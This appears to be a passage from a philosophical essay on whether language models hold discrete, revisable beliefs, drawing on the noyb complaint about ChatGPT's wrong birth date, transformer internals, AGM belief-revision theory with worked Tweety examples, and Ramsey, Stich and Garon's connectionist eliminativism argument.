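# Whether neural networks hold beliefs that can be identified and changed one at a time

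## Beliefs, propositions and what happens inside a transformer

Philosophers of mind use the word "belief" for the state of taking something to be true. People can usually change one belief and keep the rest. Someone who learns that a meeting has moved from Wednesday to Thursday may adjust a few plans, but their beliefs about geography stay the same. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also answer questions as though they took some things to be true. But training spreads what they learn over billions of numbers, and philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such a network has individual beliefs that someone could find, remove or replace.

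In April 2024 the privacy organization noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority that ChatGPT kept giving the wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb's announcement, *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, refused the man's request to correct or erase the date, saying it could not correct the data. It could filter prompts that contained his name, but only by blocking everything else about him too. The privacy campaigner Max Schrems confirmed to Fortune that he was the complainant (*meta archnemesis turns his attention to openai hallucinations*, 2024).

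His request would take a moment in a database. One row holds his name, nationality and date of birth in separate cells, so a clerk can overwrite one without changing the others. If the clerk corrects the date of birth and the program calculates his age from it, the next query also returns the right age.

*Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and three provincial regulators, accepts that ChatGPT's answers come from a vast number of statistical correlations between words or parts of words, not from a database of facts that someone could easily correct. OpenAI told the investigators that training repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers, that each adjustment depends on all the earlier ones, and that the influence of any one piece of data ends up spread across the whole model, with no index of which data changed what. The missing index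 does little to show that the model lacks separate beliefs, since a library without a catalog still holds separate books. The spread of each piece of data's influence is a harder problem for the idea that beliefs can be identified and changed one at a time.

OpenAI may try to train the model a little further on the correct fact. If that fails, it uses a blocklist that stops ChatGPT from discussing the person. It has since added a filter that can block a single detail about a public figure, and a way to make the model more likely to look a person up on the web before answering. These newer measures would meet much of Schrems's complaint, because a user would see the right date or none. But they do not change what the network learned, so if the wrong date is stored in the network, it remains there.

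### Propositions and attitudes

A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as the one Schrems objected to, that he was born on a certain day. The same proposition can be put into different words. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives the example of Galileo, who believed that the earth moves and would have said so in Italian. An English speaker who agrees with him believes the same proposition. If a correction stopped ChatGPT from giving the wrong birthday in English but not in German, one would suspect that it had only changed how ChatGPT handles certain wording.

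A propositional attitude is a state, such as believing, wanting or supposing, directed at a proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the general form as "S A that P", for a subject, an attitude and a proposition. For example, Ahmed hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life, while someone else may fear, doubt or believe it. A belief that does not match the world is mistaken, whereas a desire is only unsatisfied. A person can also suppose that it is raining, to work out whether a game would be cancelled, without believing it.

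According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, most researchers also think that a belief guides action toward whatever the believer wants and serves as a fixed point in reasoning. Someone who believes that it is raining, for example, treats the rain as settled when thinking about anything to which rain is relevant. If a chatbot gives a wrong birthday once, in a short story that a user requested, that isn't evidence that the wrong date plays either role in the chatbot.

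*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers 2025) applies these distinctions to what researchers find inside language models, much of which looks like concepts. In 2024 a team analyzed the model Claude 3 Sonnet with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite another network's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. One direction responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it, and when the team amplified it, the model talked about the bridge obsessively. This is decent evidence that the model has something like the concept of the bridge, although other bridges could activate the direction too. It is not yet evidence of a belief, because "Golden Gate Bridge" is neither true nor false. To believe that the bridge is large, the model would also need the concept of largeness, and would have to combine the two concepts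 into something that can be true or false.

A longer list of active concepts still does not show which proposition a system represents. As Chalmers points out, if "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing *kill humans* or *don't kill humans*, and the list is the same in both cases. Even the full proposition does not show the system's attitude to it, which anyone responsible for the system would want to know. A system that represents the proposition that a war has broken out may believe it, have it as a goal, or be supposing it for the sake of argument.

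Philosophers also disagree about how finely to distinguish propositions. Some treat a proposition as a structure made of concepts, and others treat it as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. On the second view, "1 + 1 = 2" and "the cosine of 0 is 1" are the same proposition, because both are true in every possible world. Few philosophers are happy to conclude that anyone who believes one also believes the other. The choice between these views affects what counts as a single belief, in a person or a network.

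What Chalmers calls generalized propositional attitudes do not require a mind, so language models could have them even if belief is a mental state and the models have no minds. Even a thermostat represents the temperature as being 60 degrees and has 70 degrees as its goal. Changing one of these states at a time raises the same problem as changing one belief at a time. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) found behavioral evidence that it is useful to describe highly capable models as holding beliefs, and that an inferred belief generally predicts a model's outputs better the more capable the model is. They treat a belief as a hidden quantity that makes sense of the outputs, which leaves open whether any particular state inside the model corresponds to it.

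### Tokens, vectors and layers

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that may have hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Each token position keeps its vector throughout the computation, and each layer adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream.

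Two kinds of layer alternate. Attention layers move information between positions: they take something from the vector at one token and add it to the vector at another. Feed-forward layers work on each position separately. Every layer reads from the stream by multiplying the vector by a matrix, and writes to it by adding its own result. After two rounds the vector at a given position is therefore

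x₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂

where x₀ is the vector for the original token, a₁ and a₂ are what the attention layers added, and m₁ and m₂ are what the feed-forward layers added. After the last layer, another matrix turns the vector into a score for every possible next token. If the prompt is "Max Schrems was born on", attention can carry information about the name to the final position, where the model has to come up with a date.

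Because everything is added into one sum, the residual stream has no built-in compartments. Rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so there is no reason to expect the 412th number in the vector to represent anything in particular. The stream also has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it. A single feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, about a hundred neurons per dimension have written to it.

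The numbers in the matrices are the model's weights. Training sets them, and in ordinary use they stay the same from one prompt to the next. The numbers the model computes from a particular prompt, including the residual stream, are its activations.

### Standing beliefs and active judgments

A similar division exists in people. Chalmers believes that Paris is the capital of France even when he is asleep. This is a standing belief (philosophers often say "dispositional"), which a person holds whether or not it is in use. An active judgment (often called "occurrent") is a thought in use at that moment, as when he judges that France has won more medals than Australia. Chalmers suggests that in a neural network, the weights would encode the standing beliefs and the activations would encode the active judgments.

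When OpenAI's web search looks up someone like Schrems, it adds the correct date to the text the model is processing. This changes the activations, and the model gives the right answer. The weights don't change, so the model can give the wrong date again in a new conversation without a search.

ChatGPT may also never have had a stable belief about Schrems's birthday. Chalmers takes a model's consistently giving the same wrong answer to suggest a false belief. If the answer changes with the wording of the prompt, he thinks it more natural to say that the model makes different judgments on different occasions and has no stable belief. noyb reports that ChatGPT repeatedly gave incorrect information about the birthday, but doesn't say whether it gave the same wrong date each time. If the dates varied, Schrems was asking OpenAI to remove a belief that the model did not have, and the fault was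 its tendency to guess.

Standing beliefs also cannot all be stored separately. Anyone who believes that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that philosophers who think of beliefs as stored representations usually call these extra beliefs implicit, meaning that the mind does not store them but can quickly derive them from something it does store. This complicates any attempt to remove a belief, since deleting a wrong birthday does little good if the model can derive it again from a wrong age.

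### Local and distributed codes

How hard it is to alter one item in a network depends on how the network stores several items together. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, explains the options with colored shapes, an example he takes from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. Suppose a network has four units, each either on or off. In a local code, each unit stands for one item, such as unit 1 for a red circle and unit 2 for a blue square, so four units cover four items. In a dense code, the whole pattern stands for the item. On-off-off-on might be the red circle and on-on-off-off the blue square. Four units have 2⁴ = 16 patterns, enough for four shapes in four colors, and no unit means anything by itself.

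Suppose unit 1 sticks at "off". Under the local code, the network loses only the red circle. Under the dense code, unit 1 was on in eight of the sixteen patterns, and each of those eight is now identical to one of the other eight. An engineer who turned off unit 1 to remove the red circle would therefore damage half the collection.

A distributed representation is a code in which each item is spread over many units and each unit helps to encode many items. The dense code is an extreme case. Olah argues that the word "distributed" covers two different things, composition and superposition. In composition, a red circle is represented as "red" plus "circle", so eight units, one for each of four colors and four shapes, can represent sixteen combinations. In superposition, items share units, as they do in the dense code. Networks can mix the two. In one of Thorpe's codes, units A and B together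 represent green, and units D and E together represent square. No single unit represents green, but green still has its own direction in the space of activations, which somebody could in principle find and alter. Olah notes that such sharing is possible when features are sparse, meaning that only a few are present at any one time. Knowing that a network's representations are distributed is therefore not enough to tell whether they can be divided into separate pieces.

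Researchers investigate this with probes and interventions. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's activations. In an example that Chalmers discusses, researchers trained a network to play the board game Othello, then trained a probe that could detect from the network's activations whether square e4 held a black tile. An intervention changes the activations while the model is running, so that researchers can see what else changes. When the researchers changed the Othello network's activations from the pattern for a black tile on e4 to the pattern for a white one, the network then chose moves that suited a white tile.

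The intervention matters because a probe can detect a property that the network doesn't represent as such. Olah imagines a network with a separate unit for every colored shape. A probe for "red" would work perfectly by adding up the units for red circles, red squares and other red shapes, although nothing in the network represents red as such. Chalmers connects probes and interventions with two ideas about what makes a state represent something. One is that the state carries the information, which a probe shows, and the other is that the rest of the system uses it, which an intervention tests.

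Both kinds of test have now been applied well beyond board games. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) covers six open-source models that read sequences from hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between unseen states and emit symbols. An ideal observer of such a process would track how probable each unseen state is. Across 40 processes, chosen because the language models predicted them almost optimally, linear probes recovered those probabilities from the residual stream with a peak fit (R²) of between 0.83 and 0.99, where 1 is perfect. The probabilities were also causally relevant to the models' predictions. This is strong evidence that a transformer can carry a precise, usable estimate of a process's unseen state. But a "belief state" here is a whole probability distribution over unseen states, which is quite different from the belief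 that a certain man was born on a certain day.

Logicians have worked out in some detail what it takes to give up or replace a single belief, and there are three main views on whether a transformer could do it. The first is that a network that spreads everything it has learned over the same weights contains no separate beliefs. The second is that separate beliefs exist in the network's activity, where researchers can find them. The third is that beliefs are patterns in what the whole system does and would do, and need no separate parts. These views differ on whether anyone can read a single belief from a model's activations, whether there is only one correct way to divide a network into beliefs, whether a particular belief contributes to a particular inference, and whether anyone can change one belief while unrelated beliefs stay the same.

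## What the theory of belief revision asks of a believer

Schrems asked OpenAI to correct or erase his date of birth, and logicians treat those as two different operations. Erasing the date would leave ChatGPT with no view about when he was born, while correcting it would give ChatGPT a new view and whatever follows from it, such as his age. The standard theory of both operations is called AGM, after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who presented it in *On the logic of theory change* (1985). It concerns which changes of belief are rational for any believer, whether human or machine.

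According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, the theory grew out of computer scientists' work on updating databases and philosophers' work on rational changes of belief. Alchourrón and Makinson had earlier studied a similar problem in changing legal codes, where repealing one provision achieves little if the remaining provisions still imply it.

### Belief sets and three ways to change them

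AGM represents a believer by a belief set, usually written K, which contains every sentence the believer is committed to, including all the logical consequences of those sentences. Formally, K = Cn(K), where Cn(X) is the set of all logical consequences of a set of sentences X. A belief set therefore contains implicit beliefs as well as any the believer stores.

The theory defines three operations on a belief set K. Expansion, written K+A, adds the sentence A and everything that follows from A and K together, and removes nothing, so K+A = Cn(K ∪ {A}). Contraction, written K÷A, removes A. Revision, written K∗A, adds A and removes enough of the old beliefs to keep the result consistent.

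Expansion is safe only when A does not conflict with K. In classical logic every sentence follows from a contradiction, so someone who adds A while still believing ¬A ("not A") ends up committed to every sentence in the language. Contraction takes more than crossing out a sentence, because the sentences that remain may still imply it. Usually there are several ways to stop them from doing so. Peppas and Williams (1995), in *Constructive Modelings for Theory Change*, accordingly call contraction and revision "nonunique", and say that logic and set theory alone cannot define them. AGM instead constrains the two operations with postulates:

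| Postulate | Revision by A | Contraction by A |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K∗A = Cn(K∗A) | K÷A = Cn(K÷A) |
| Success | A ∈ K∗A | A ∉ K÷A, unless A is a logical truth |
| Inclusion | K∗A ⊆ K+A | K÷A ⊆ K |
| Vacuity | If ¬A ∉ K, then K∗A = K+A | If A ∉ K, then K÷A = K |
| Extensionality | If A and B are logically equivalent, K∗A = K∗B | If A and B are logically equivalent, K÷A = K÷B |
| Consistency | K∗A is consistent if A is | |
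| Recovery | | K ⊆ (K÷A)+A |

Success requires that a revision add A and that a contraction remove it. Inclusion allows a revision to add only what follows from A together with the old beliefs, and allows a contraction to add nothing. Vacuity requires that a revision remove nothing if A is consistent with the old beliefs, and that a contraction change nothing if A was not among them. Extensionality requires that the result not depend on how A is worded. Recovery requires that someone who gives up A and then takes it back regain all their old beliefs.

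Each operation also has two supplementary postulates about conjunctions. For example, if a belief would survive giving up A and would also survive giving up B, it should survive giving up "A and B".

Logicians dispute some of the theory's postulates. One is success, which requires a believer to accept any new information it receives. A chatbot that always followed this rule would believe anything a user told it, so several variants of the theory let the believer reject new information. In Makinson's "screened revision", for instance, certain core beliefs are protected from revision, and the believer accepts new information only if it is consistent with them.

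### The Levi and Harper identities

Two equations connect revision with contraction. The Levi identity is

K∗A = (K÷¬A)+A

To revise by A, in other words, first give up ¬A and then add A. Giving up ¬A makes room, so that the addition can't produce a contradiction. The Harper identity goes the other way:

K÷A = K ∩ (K∗¬A)

A believer who gives up A should keep only those current beliefs that would also survive learning that A is false. If learning this changes the believer's beliefs as little as possible, the ones left in place are a good candidate for what should remain after giving up A.

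Schulte, in *How do the Harper and Levi Identities Constrain Belief Change?*, traces the Levi identity to Levi's *Subjunctives, dispositions and chances* (1977) and the Harper identity to Harper's *Rational Conceptual Change* (1977). In the usual Bayesian account of learning, evidence gets a probability of 1 once a person accepts it and keeps that probability permanently. Harper wanted to allow for someone later finding out that the evidence was wrong.

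Both identities equate only the results of changes, so a system can satisfy the Levi identity without passing through a moment at which it has no view about A. In a later article, Levi maintained the stronger view that every legitimate change should be analyzable as a sequence of legitimate expansions and contractions. On this view, a direct switch from ¬A to A is justified only if such a sequence would justify it.

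### A bird that does not fly

Booth and Meyer, in *Belief Change*, introduce the subject with Tweety, a bird that turns out to be an ostrich. A simpler version uses two basic sentences, b ("Tweety is a bird") and f ("Tweety flies"). The believer starts with b and "if b then f", and so also believes f. The believer then learns that Tweety does not fly, and can't keep both b and "if b then f", because together they imply f.

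Two basic sentences give four possible worlds, or ways things could be. The believer ranks them by plausibility, with lower numbers for more plausible worlds. The world that fits all of K, in which Tweety is a bird and flies, has rank 0.

| World | Bird | Flies | Rank | Rank after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bf | yes | yes | 0 | 0 |
| b¬f | yes | no | 1 | 2 |
| ¬bf | no | yes | 2 | 2 |
| ¬b¬f | no | no | 2 | 1 |

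Booth and Meyer give a rule for each operation. Revision by A keeps only the lowest-ranked worlds in which A is true. Contraction by A keeps the worlds that fit K and adds the lowest-ranked worlds in which A is false. Either way, the new belief set contains every sentence that is true in all the resulting worlds.

Take the original ranks first. The news ¬f is true in b¬f, which has rank 1, and in ¬b¬f, which has rank 2. Revision keeps only b¬f, so

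K∗¬f = Cn({b, ¬f})

The believer now thinks that Tweety is a bird that does not fly, and has given up "if b then f". To contract by f, the believer starts with bf and adds b¬f. Tweety is a bird in both worlds but flies in only one, so

K÷f = Cn({b})

The believer still thinks that Tweety is a bird, and has no view about whether it flies.

Both identities hold. For the Levi identity, adding ¬f to K÷f gives Cn({b, ¬f}), which is K∗¬f. For the Harper identity, the sentences in both K and K∗¬f are those true in both bf and b¬f. These are exactly the consequences of b, which make up K÷f.

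The last column swaps the ranks of b¬f and ¬b¬f. K does not change, because bf still has rank 0, and the news is the same. But the lowest-ranked world in which Tweety doesn't fly is now ¬b¬f, so K∗¬f = Cn({¬b, ¬f}). The believer has kept "if b then f" and concluded that Tweety is not a bird. The contraction K÷f now contains what is true in both bf and ¬b¬f, namely that Tweety is a bird if and only if it flies, so it has lost b as well. Both identities still hold.

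So a believer needs a priority ordering, as well as its belief set and the new information, to determine what to believe next. The ordering determines which beliefs the believer gives up first when it can't keep them all.

### Where the priorities come from

An ordering of worlds determines an ordering of beliefs, which logicians call entrenchment. A belief's entrenchment is the rank of the lowest-ranked world in which it is false. With the original ranks, b is false only in worlds of rank 2, while "if b then f" is false in a world of rank 1, so the believer gives up "if b then f" first. The swap reverses these ranks, so the believer gives up b first.

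Gärdenfors suggested that people should give up the beliefs with the least explanatory power, which usually means keeping laws of nature and giving up single facts. This advice suits physics but is less helpful in the Tweety example, where it favors keeping "birds fly" over "this is a bird". Someone looking at an ostrich would do better to give up the generalization. Almeida and Casals (2026) observe in *From Doyle to AGM* that the theory requires such preferences among beliefs but offers limited guidance on how to get them from users, data or experts.

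The original construction by Alchourrón and colleagues makes the choice explicit without mentioning worlds. It collects the largest subsets of K that don't imply the unwanted sentence, selects the best of them, and keeps whatever the selected subsets have in common. There are two such subsets for f, Cn({b}) and Cn({b if and only if f}). Someone who can't choose between them keeps only what they share, which is "if f then b" and its consequences. After adding ¬f, that person believes only that Tweety does not fly.

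The damage is worse in a larger language. Suppose K also contains the sentence that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, and the believer ranks every world outside K equally. If the believer then learns that Tweety does not fly, they lose the belief about Shakespeare. This policy, called full meet revision, is obviously bad, but Aravanis (2025) points out in *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl* that it satisfies all of the AGM postulates. The postulates don't mention unrelated beliefs, so protecting them depends on the ordering.

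After one revision, the believer also needs an ordering for the next. Suppose that the believer with the original ranks has accepted ¬f and then hears that "if b then f" was right all along. Under natural revision, the news that Tweety doesn't fly moved b¬f to the front and left the other worlds in their old order. Among the worlds where "if b then f" is true, bf is then the most plausible, so the believer goes back to thinking that Tweety flies. Under lexicographic revision, the same news moved every world in which Tweety doesn't fly ahead of every world in which it does. The most plausible remaining world is then ¬b¬f, so the believer decides that Tweety isn't a bird. The two policies gave the same beliefs after the first piece of news, and both satisfy the best-known postulates for repeated revision, which Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed. Someone who makes a series of changes to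 a system therefore has to consider how each change affects the ordering as well as the beliefs.

### Lists of beliefs and sets of worlds

A belief set treats all its members alike. If it contains "Shakespeare wrote Hamlet", it also contains "Shakespeare or Dickens wrote Hamlet", which hardly anyone would believe for its own sake. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed working instead with belief bases, which list only the beliefs a person holds independently. The person's other beliefs follow from these. When the base no longer supports a derived belief, the person gives that belief up too.

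In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe's base contains p (the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy) and q (Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it). Bob's contains p and "p if and only if q". Their belief sets are the same, but because their bases differ, they respond differently when they learn that p is false. Abe still believes that Smith will vote for the subsidy, while Bob concludes that she won't.

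A believer whose beliefs are stored as a base still needs priorities. Tweety's case as a base is {b, if b then f}. To give up f, the believer must drop one of the two items, and the base doesn't determine which. Booth and Meyer say more generally that both belief sets and belief bases need additional structure to give a unique answer.

The two approaches differ on recovery, the most disputed of the postulates. Suppose someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and gives up the belief that she had a child. Later a reliable source says that she did have a child. By recovery, the belief that she had a son and a daughter should return, even though its only source was the novel. Recovery requires the belief set to keep "if she had a child, she had a son" throughout, although that sentence was in the set only because it follows from "she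 had a son".

Tweety's case with the swapped ranks works in the same way. Contracting the belief set by f leaves "Tweety is a bird if and only if it flies", so adding f again brings b back. Contracting the base leaves only "if b then f". Adding f to that does not bring b back, because the believer never independently held that whatever flies is a bird. I find no fault with the second result on intuitive grounds, and most people would probably

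 prefer it.

Schulte proves that, under mild assumptions, a contraction on belief sets can come from a revision by the Harper identity if and only if it satisfies recovery. Rejecting recovery therefore means rejecting the Harper identity too. The Levi identity does not depend on recovery. It corresponds to the inclusion postulate for revision, which is much less controversial.

A good replacement is also hard to find. The best-known attempt, severe withdrawal, avoids recovery but makes unrelated beliefs interfere with each other. Suppose a scholar believes that her car is in front of the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. Under severe withdrawal, either giving up the belief about the car would make her give up the one about Shakespeare, or giving up the belief about Shakespeare would make her give up the one about the car. Since experts disagree about recovery, a language model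 that violates it does not by that alone fail at belief revision.

Grove (1988), in *Two modellings for theory change*, represents a believer's state with possible worlds instead of sentences. The state is a set of worlds with larger and larger spheres of worlds around it. For Tweety with the original ranks, the innermost sphere contains only bf, the next adds b¬f, and the outermost contains all four worlds. To revise by ¬f, the believer finds the smallest sphere that contains a world where Tweety doesn't fly, and keeps only those worlds from that sphere. Grove proved that the revisions one can build this way are exactly those that satisfy all eight postulates, six basic and two supplementary. The operations in the Tweety example likewise moved worlds in and out of a set, without looking up or deleting a stored sentence.

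### What the theory idealizes

No one believes all the consequences of their beliefs. Someone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic may have no opinion about a theorem that follows from them. Levi answered that a belief set describes what people are committed to believing, and that their performance usually falls short. This is reasonable for a theory of rationality, but it means that K doesn't correspond to anything one could measure in a person or a network.

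Inconsistency is a more serious difficulty. The only inconsistent belief set is the one that contains every sentence. If a chatbot accepts a claim in one conversation and its negation in another, and both go into its belief set, it is committed to every sentence. Belief bases handle this better, because two inconsistent bases can differ both in their contradictions and in everything else they contain.

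Belief in AGM is also all or nothing. Entrenchment measures how readily someone would give a belief up, not how confident they are in it. Language models compute graded numbers, so anyone who applies AGM to them has to decide how much confidence counts as belief, and a simple cutoff can produce contradictions. Suppose the cutoff is 99% and a lottery has 1,000 tickets, one of which will win. Each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing, so the belief set includes, for each ticket, the belief that it will lose. By closure, it also includes the claim that every ticket will lose, which contradicts the belief that one will win.

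The theory also assumes that new information describes a world that has not changed. Suppose someone knows that either a book or a magazine is on a table, but not both. If they learn that the book is there, they should conclude that the magazine is not. But if they learn that someone has since put a book there, the magazine may still be there too. Logicians call this second kind of change an update. Correcting a model's belief about Schrems's birthday would be a revision, while telling it about a newly elected president would be an update.

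The two identities apply to one sentence at a time. Chandler and Booth (2025), in *Parallel Belief Revision via Order Aggregation*, explain why the identities do not extend to several sentences in the obvious way. Someone could stop believing that Ann is out and stop believing that Bob is out, while still believing that at least one of them is. If they then add the beliefs that Ann is in and that Bob is in, their beliefs contradict each other. Chandler and Booth's solution for a single step is to revise by the conjunction, "Ann and Bob are both in".

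### Four requirements on a believer

The question of whether a network can revise its beliefs involves four requirements. Identification requires a definite, discoverable fact about whether the system believes a given proposition. Selective change requires adding or removing one belief, along with its consequences, without changing unrelated beliefs. A priority ordering determines which beliefs are given up first. Separate storage, a stronger requirement, means that each belief has its own part or state in the system.

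Under AGM's vacuity postulate, the right way to revise a belief set K by A depends on whether K contains ¬A. If there is no fact about whether it does, there is no fact about what the revised set should be. AGM doesn't require anyone to know whether K contains ¬A, but anyone who wants to check whether a change succeeded must be able to find out.

Belief revision theory may apply to a neural network without anyone looking inside it. Aravanis studies small networks whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1, and represents what they have learned as belief sets, based on their input-output behavior. For example, a network that outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1 behaves like the sentence "x₁ and x₂". Aravanis shows that AGM-style revisions and contractions can model how these belief sets change during training. This is good evidence that the theory can describe a network without anyone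 finding sentences in its weights. It is weaker evidence that anyone could choose a single belief and change it, because the logic describes changes that training has already made. A transformer also has far too many possible inputs for anyone to list.

Contraction and revision are meant to change beliefs selectively, but full meet revision shows that the postulates alone do not guarantee this. A believer also needs a suitable priority ordering to keep its beliefs about Shakespeare intact when it learns something about Tweety. By Grove's theorem, any believer whose revisions satisfy all eight postulates behaves as though it had a priority ordering, whether or not that ordering is suitable. The ordering need not be written down anywhere. In *Elementary Iterated Revision and the Levi Identity*, Chandler and Booth (2019) use such an ordering to represent an agent's dispositions to revise, and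 show that, given the two identities, the same ordering also represents its dispositions to contract.

None of this requires beliefs to be stored separately. Both identities hold in Grove's models, which contain no stored sentences. Booth and Meyer explain that AGM works at the "knowledge level", where the particular sentences used to write down a believer's beliefs are largely irrelevant. Chandler and Booth (2025) explicitly make no assumption about the internal structure of a belief state. Even a belief base need not be a list inside the believer. Abe and Bob differ in what they would conclude from the same news, and two networks could differ in that way even if, within each network, everything it had learned was spread over the same weights.

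It is no more plausible that a believer stores Grove's worlds as a literal list. With 300 basic sentences there are 2³⁰⁰ worlds, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so any real believer must use a more compact code. Exact revision is also intractable in the worst case, as Almeida and Casals note, so real systems will often have to approximate it. But neither fact is a reason to expect a code with one part per belief rather than a distributed one.

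The identities therefore require that beliefs can be identified and changed selectively, and that they have an order of priority. They don't require each belief to be stored separately, so showing that a network lacks separate storage is not enough to show that it can't revise its beliefs. Researchers can test a language model against the postulates using only its answers.

Separate storage matters more to someone who wants to change a belief by acting on part of the system. In model editing, for example, engineers alter a model's weights so that it treats a chosen fact as different. A believer with the right dispositions needs only new information to revise a belief, but an engineer has to know which weights to alter, which would be easier if each belief had its own. Even then, deleting the weights for one belief might not be enough, because the model might derive that belief again from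 others.

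## The view that distributed networks contain no separate beliefs

An engineer can delete one belief by changing weights only if some of the weights belong to that belief. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that in one class of neural networks, no weights belong to any particular belief. They also concluded that if human memory works like those networks, people have no beliefs, at least as common sense conceives of them.

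Ramsey and colleagues claimed that if human memory works like these networks, then people do not have beliefs. They did not argue that it does work that way, and in 1990 they thought it too early to tell. Someone who is certain that people have beliefs can accept the claim and conclude that the networks are a poor account of human memory. Ramsey and colleagues expected critics of neural-network psychology, such as Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, to welcome the argument for that reason.

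In philosophy, eliminativism is the claim that things of some kind do not exist. Nearly everyone is an eliminativist about witches, and chemists are eliminativists about phlogiston, the substance their predecessors thought burning materials gave off. But replacing a mistaken theory does not always mean rejecting the things it described. Copernicus replaced Ptolemy's account of the planets and still held that planets exist. Ramsey and colleagues admit that nobody has a general rule for telling the two kinds of case apart, and they regard it as a judgment call that depends on how deeply the things in the new theory differ from those in the old one. Their case therefore rests on a contrast between what people ordinarily assume about beliefs and what happens in a certain kind of network.

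### Henry and Inspector Clouseau

According to Ramsey and colleagues, when people explain each other's behavior by beliefs, they assume that beliefs are functionally discrete, have meaning, and cause other beliefs and, in the end, behavior. "Functionally discrete" means roughly that a person can gain or lose beliefs one at a time. Ramsey and colleagues call these three assumptions propositional modularity.

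Their example of discreteness is Henry, who wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. The story makes sense, although Henry could not have had that belief without many others about cars, keys and refrigerators. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, adds that such a story can't be strictly true. For example, if Henry forgets that he has unplugged the phone, he also forgets that he has unplugged something. The requirement of selective change already allows for this, since it covers a belief together with its consequences.

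The example of Inspector Clouseau illustrates how beliefs act as causes. The butler has told him that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train is out of service. Either belief would be enough for him to infer that the butler is lying. He may use one belief or both, and people assume that there is usually a fact about which he used. He may have believed for months that the hotel was closed without using that belief in this inference.

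Desires work the same way. Alice wants to send some email and talk to her research assistant, and she could do both at her office. Perhaps she went only because she wanted to talk to her assistant, even though her desire to send email would have been enough if the assistant had been away.

Most earlier psychological models of memory fit these assumptions easily. In a semantic network like those Allan Collins and Ross Quillian developed, each proposition has its own node, with labeled links to the concepts in it. A researcher can delete the node for "cats have paws" and leave the rest unchanged, or trace a search through the network to see whether it reached that node.

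### Network A

Ramsey and colleagues contrast these models with networks that meet three conditions. First, the network's code must be widely distributed, so that nobody can isolate the representation of a particular proposition in its units, weights or biases. Second, the network must be subsymbolic, meaning that no hidden unit or small group of hidden units stands for anything as familiar as fur. The term comes from Smolensky's *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), which describes models whose variables stand for features finer than the concepts people consciously use. Third, the network's proponents must offer it as an account of memory itself, in competition with semantic networks, and not of the hardware on which a semantic network might run.

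Dennett (1989), in *Mother Nature versus the Walking Encyclopedia*, describes what a distributed code can look like. One hidden unit may seem to be a symbol for dogs because it is on whenever the subject is dogs, yet the network recognizes dogs almost as well with that unit disabled. If someone instead disables the units that seemed to mean nothing and keeps the apparent symbols, the network stops working.

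To have a concrete case, Ramsey and colleagues built Network A, which judges whether propositions about animals are true. It has 16 input units, 4 hidden units and 1 output unit. Each proposition has a code of 16 digits, eight for the animal and eight for the feature, and each digit turns one input unit on (1) or off (0). "Dogs have fur" is 11000011 00001111. The training set contained 16 propositions:

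| Feature | Code | Dogs (11000011) | Cats (11001100) | Fish (11110000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fur | 00001111 | true | true | |
| paws | 00110011 | true | true | |
| fleas | 00111111 | true | true | false |
| legs | 00111100 | true | *untrained* | false |
| scales | 00110000 | false | *untrained* | true |
| fins | 00001100 | false | false | true |
| gills | 00000011 | | false | true |

Each hidden unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant called a bias, and squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1. The output unit does the same with the activity of the four hidden units. In symbols, the activity of hidden unit j and the final output are

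hⱼ = s(bⱼ + w₁ⱼx₁ + … + w₁₆ⱼx₁₆)

y = s(c + v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + v₃h₃ + v₄h₄)

where the x's are the digits of the code, the w's and v's are weights, the b's and c are biases, and s is the squeezing function. An output near 1 means "true" and an output near 0 means "false". Ramsey and colleagues trained the network by backpropagation, a standard method that repeatedly adjusts the weights and biases to reduce the error. They stopped when every true proposition gave an output above 0.9 and every false one gave an output below 0.1.

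The network then gave the right answers to two propositions outside its training set, accepting "Cats have legs" and rejecting "Cats have scales". Some critics had said that networks of this kind could not generalize at all.

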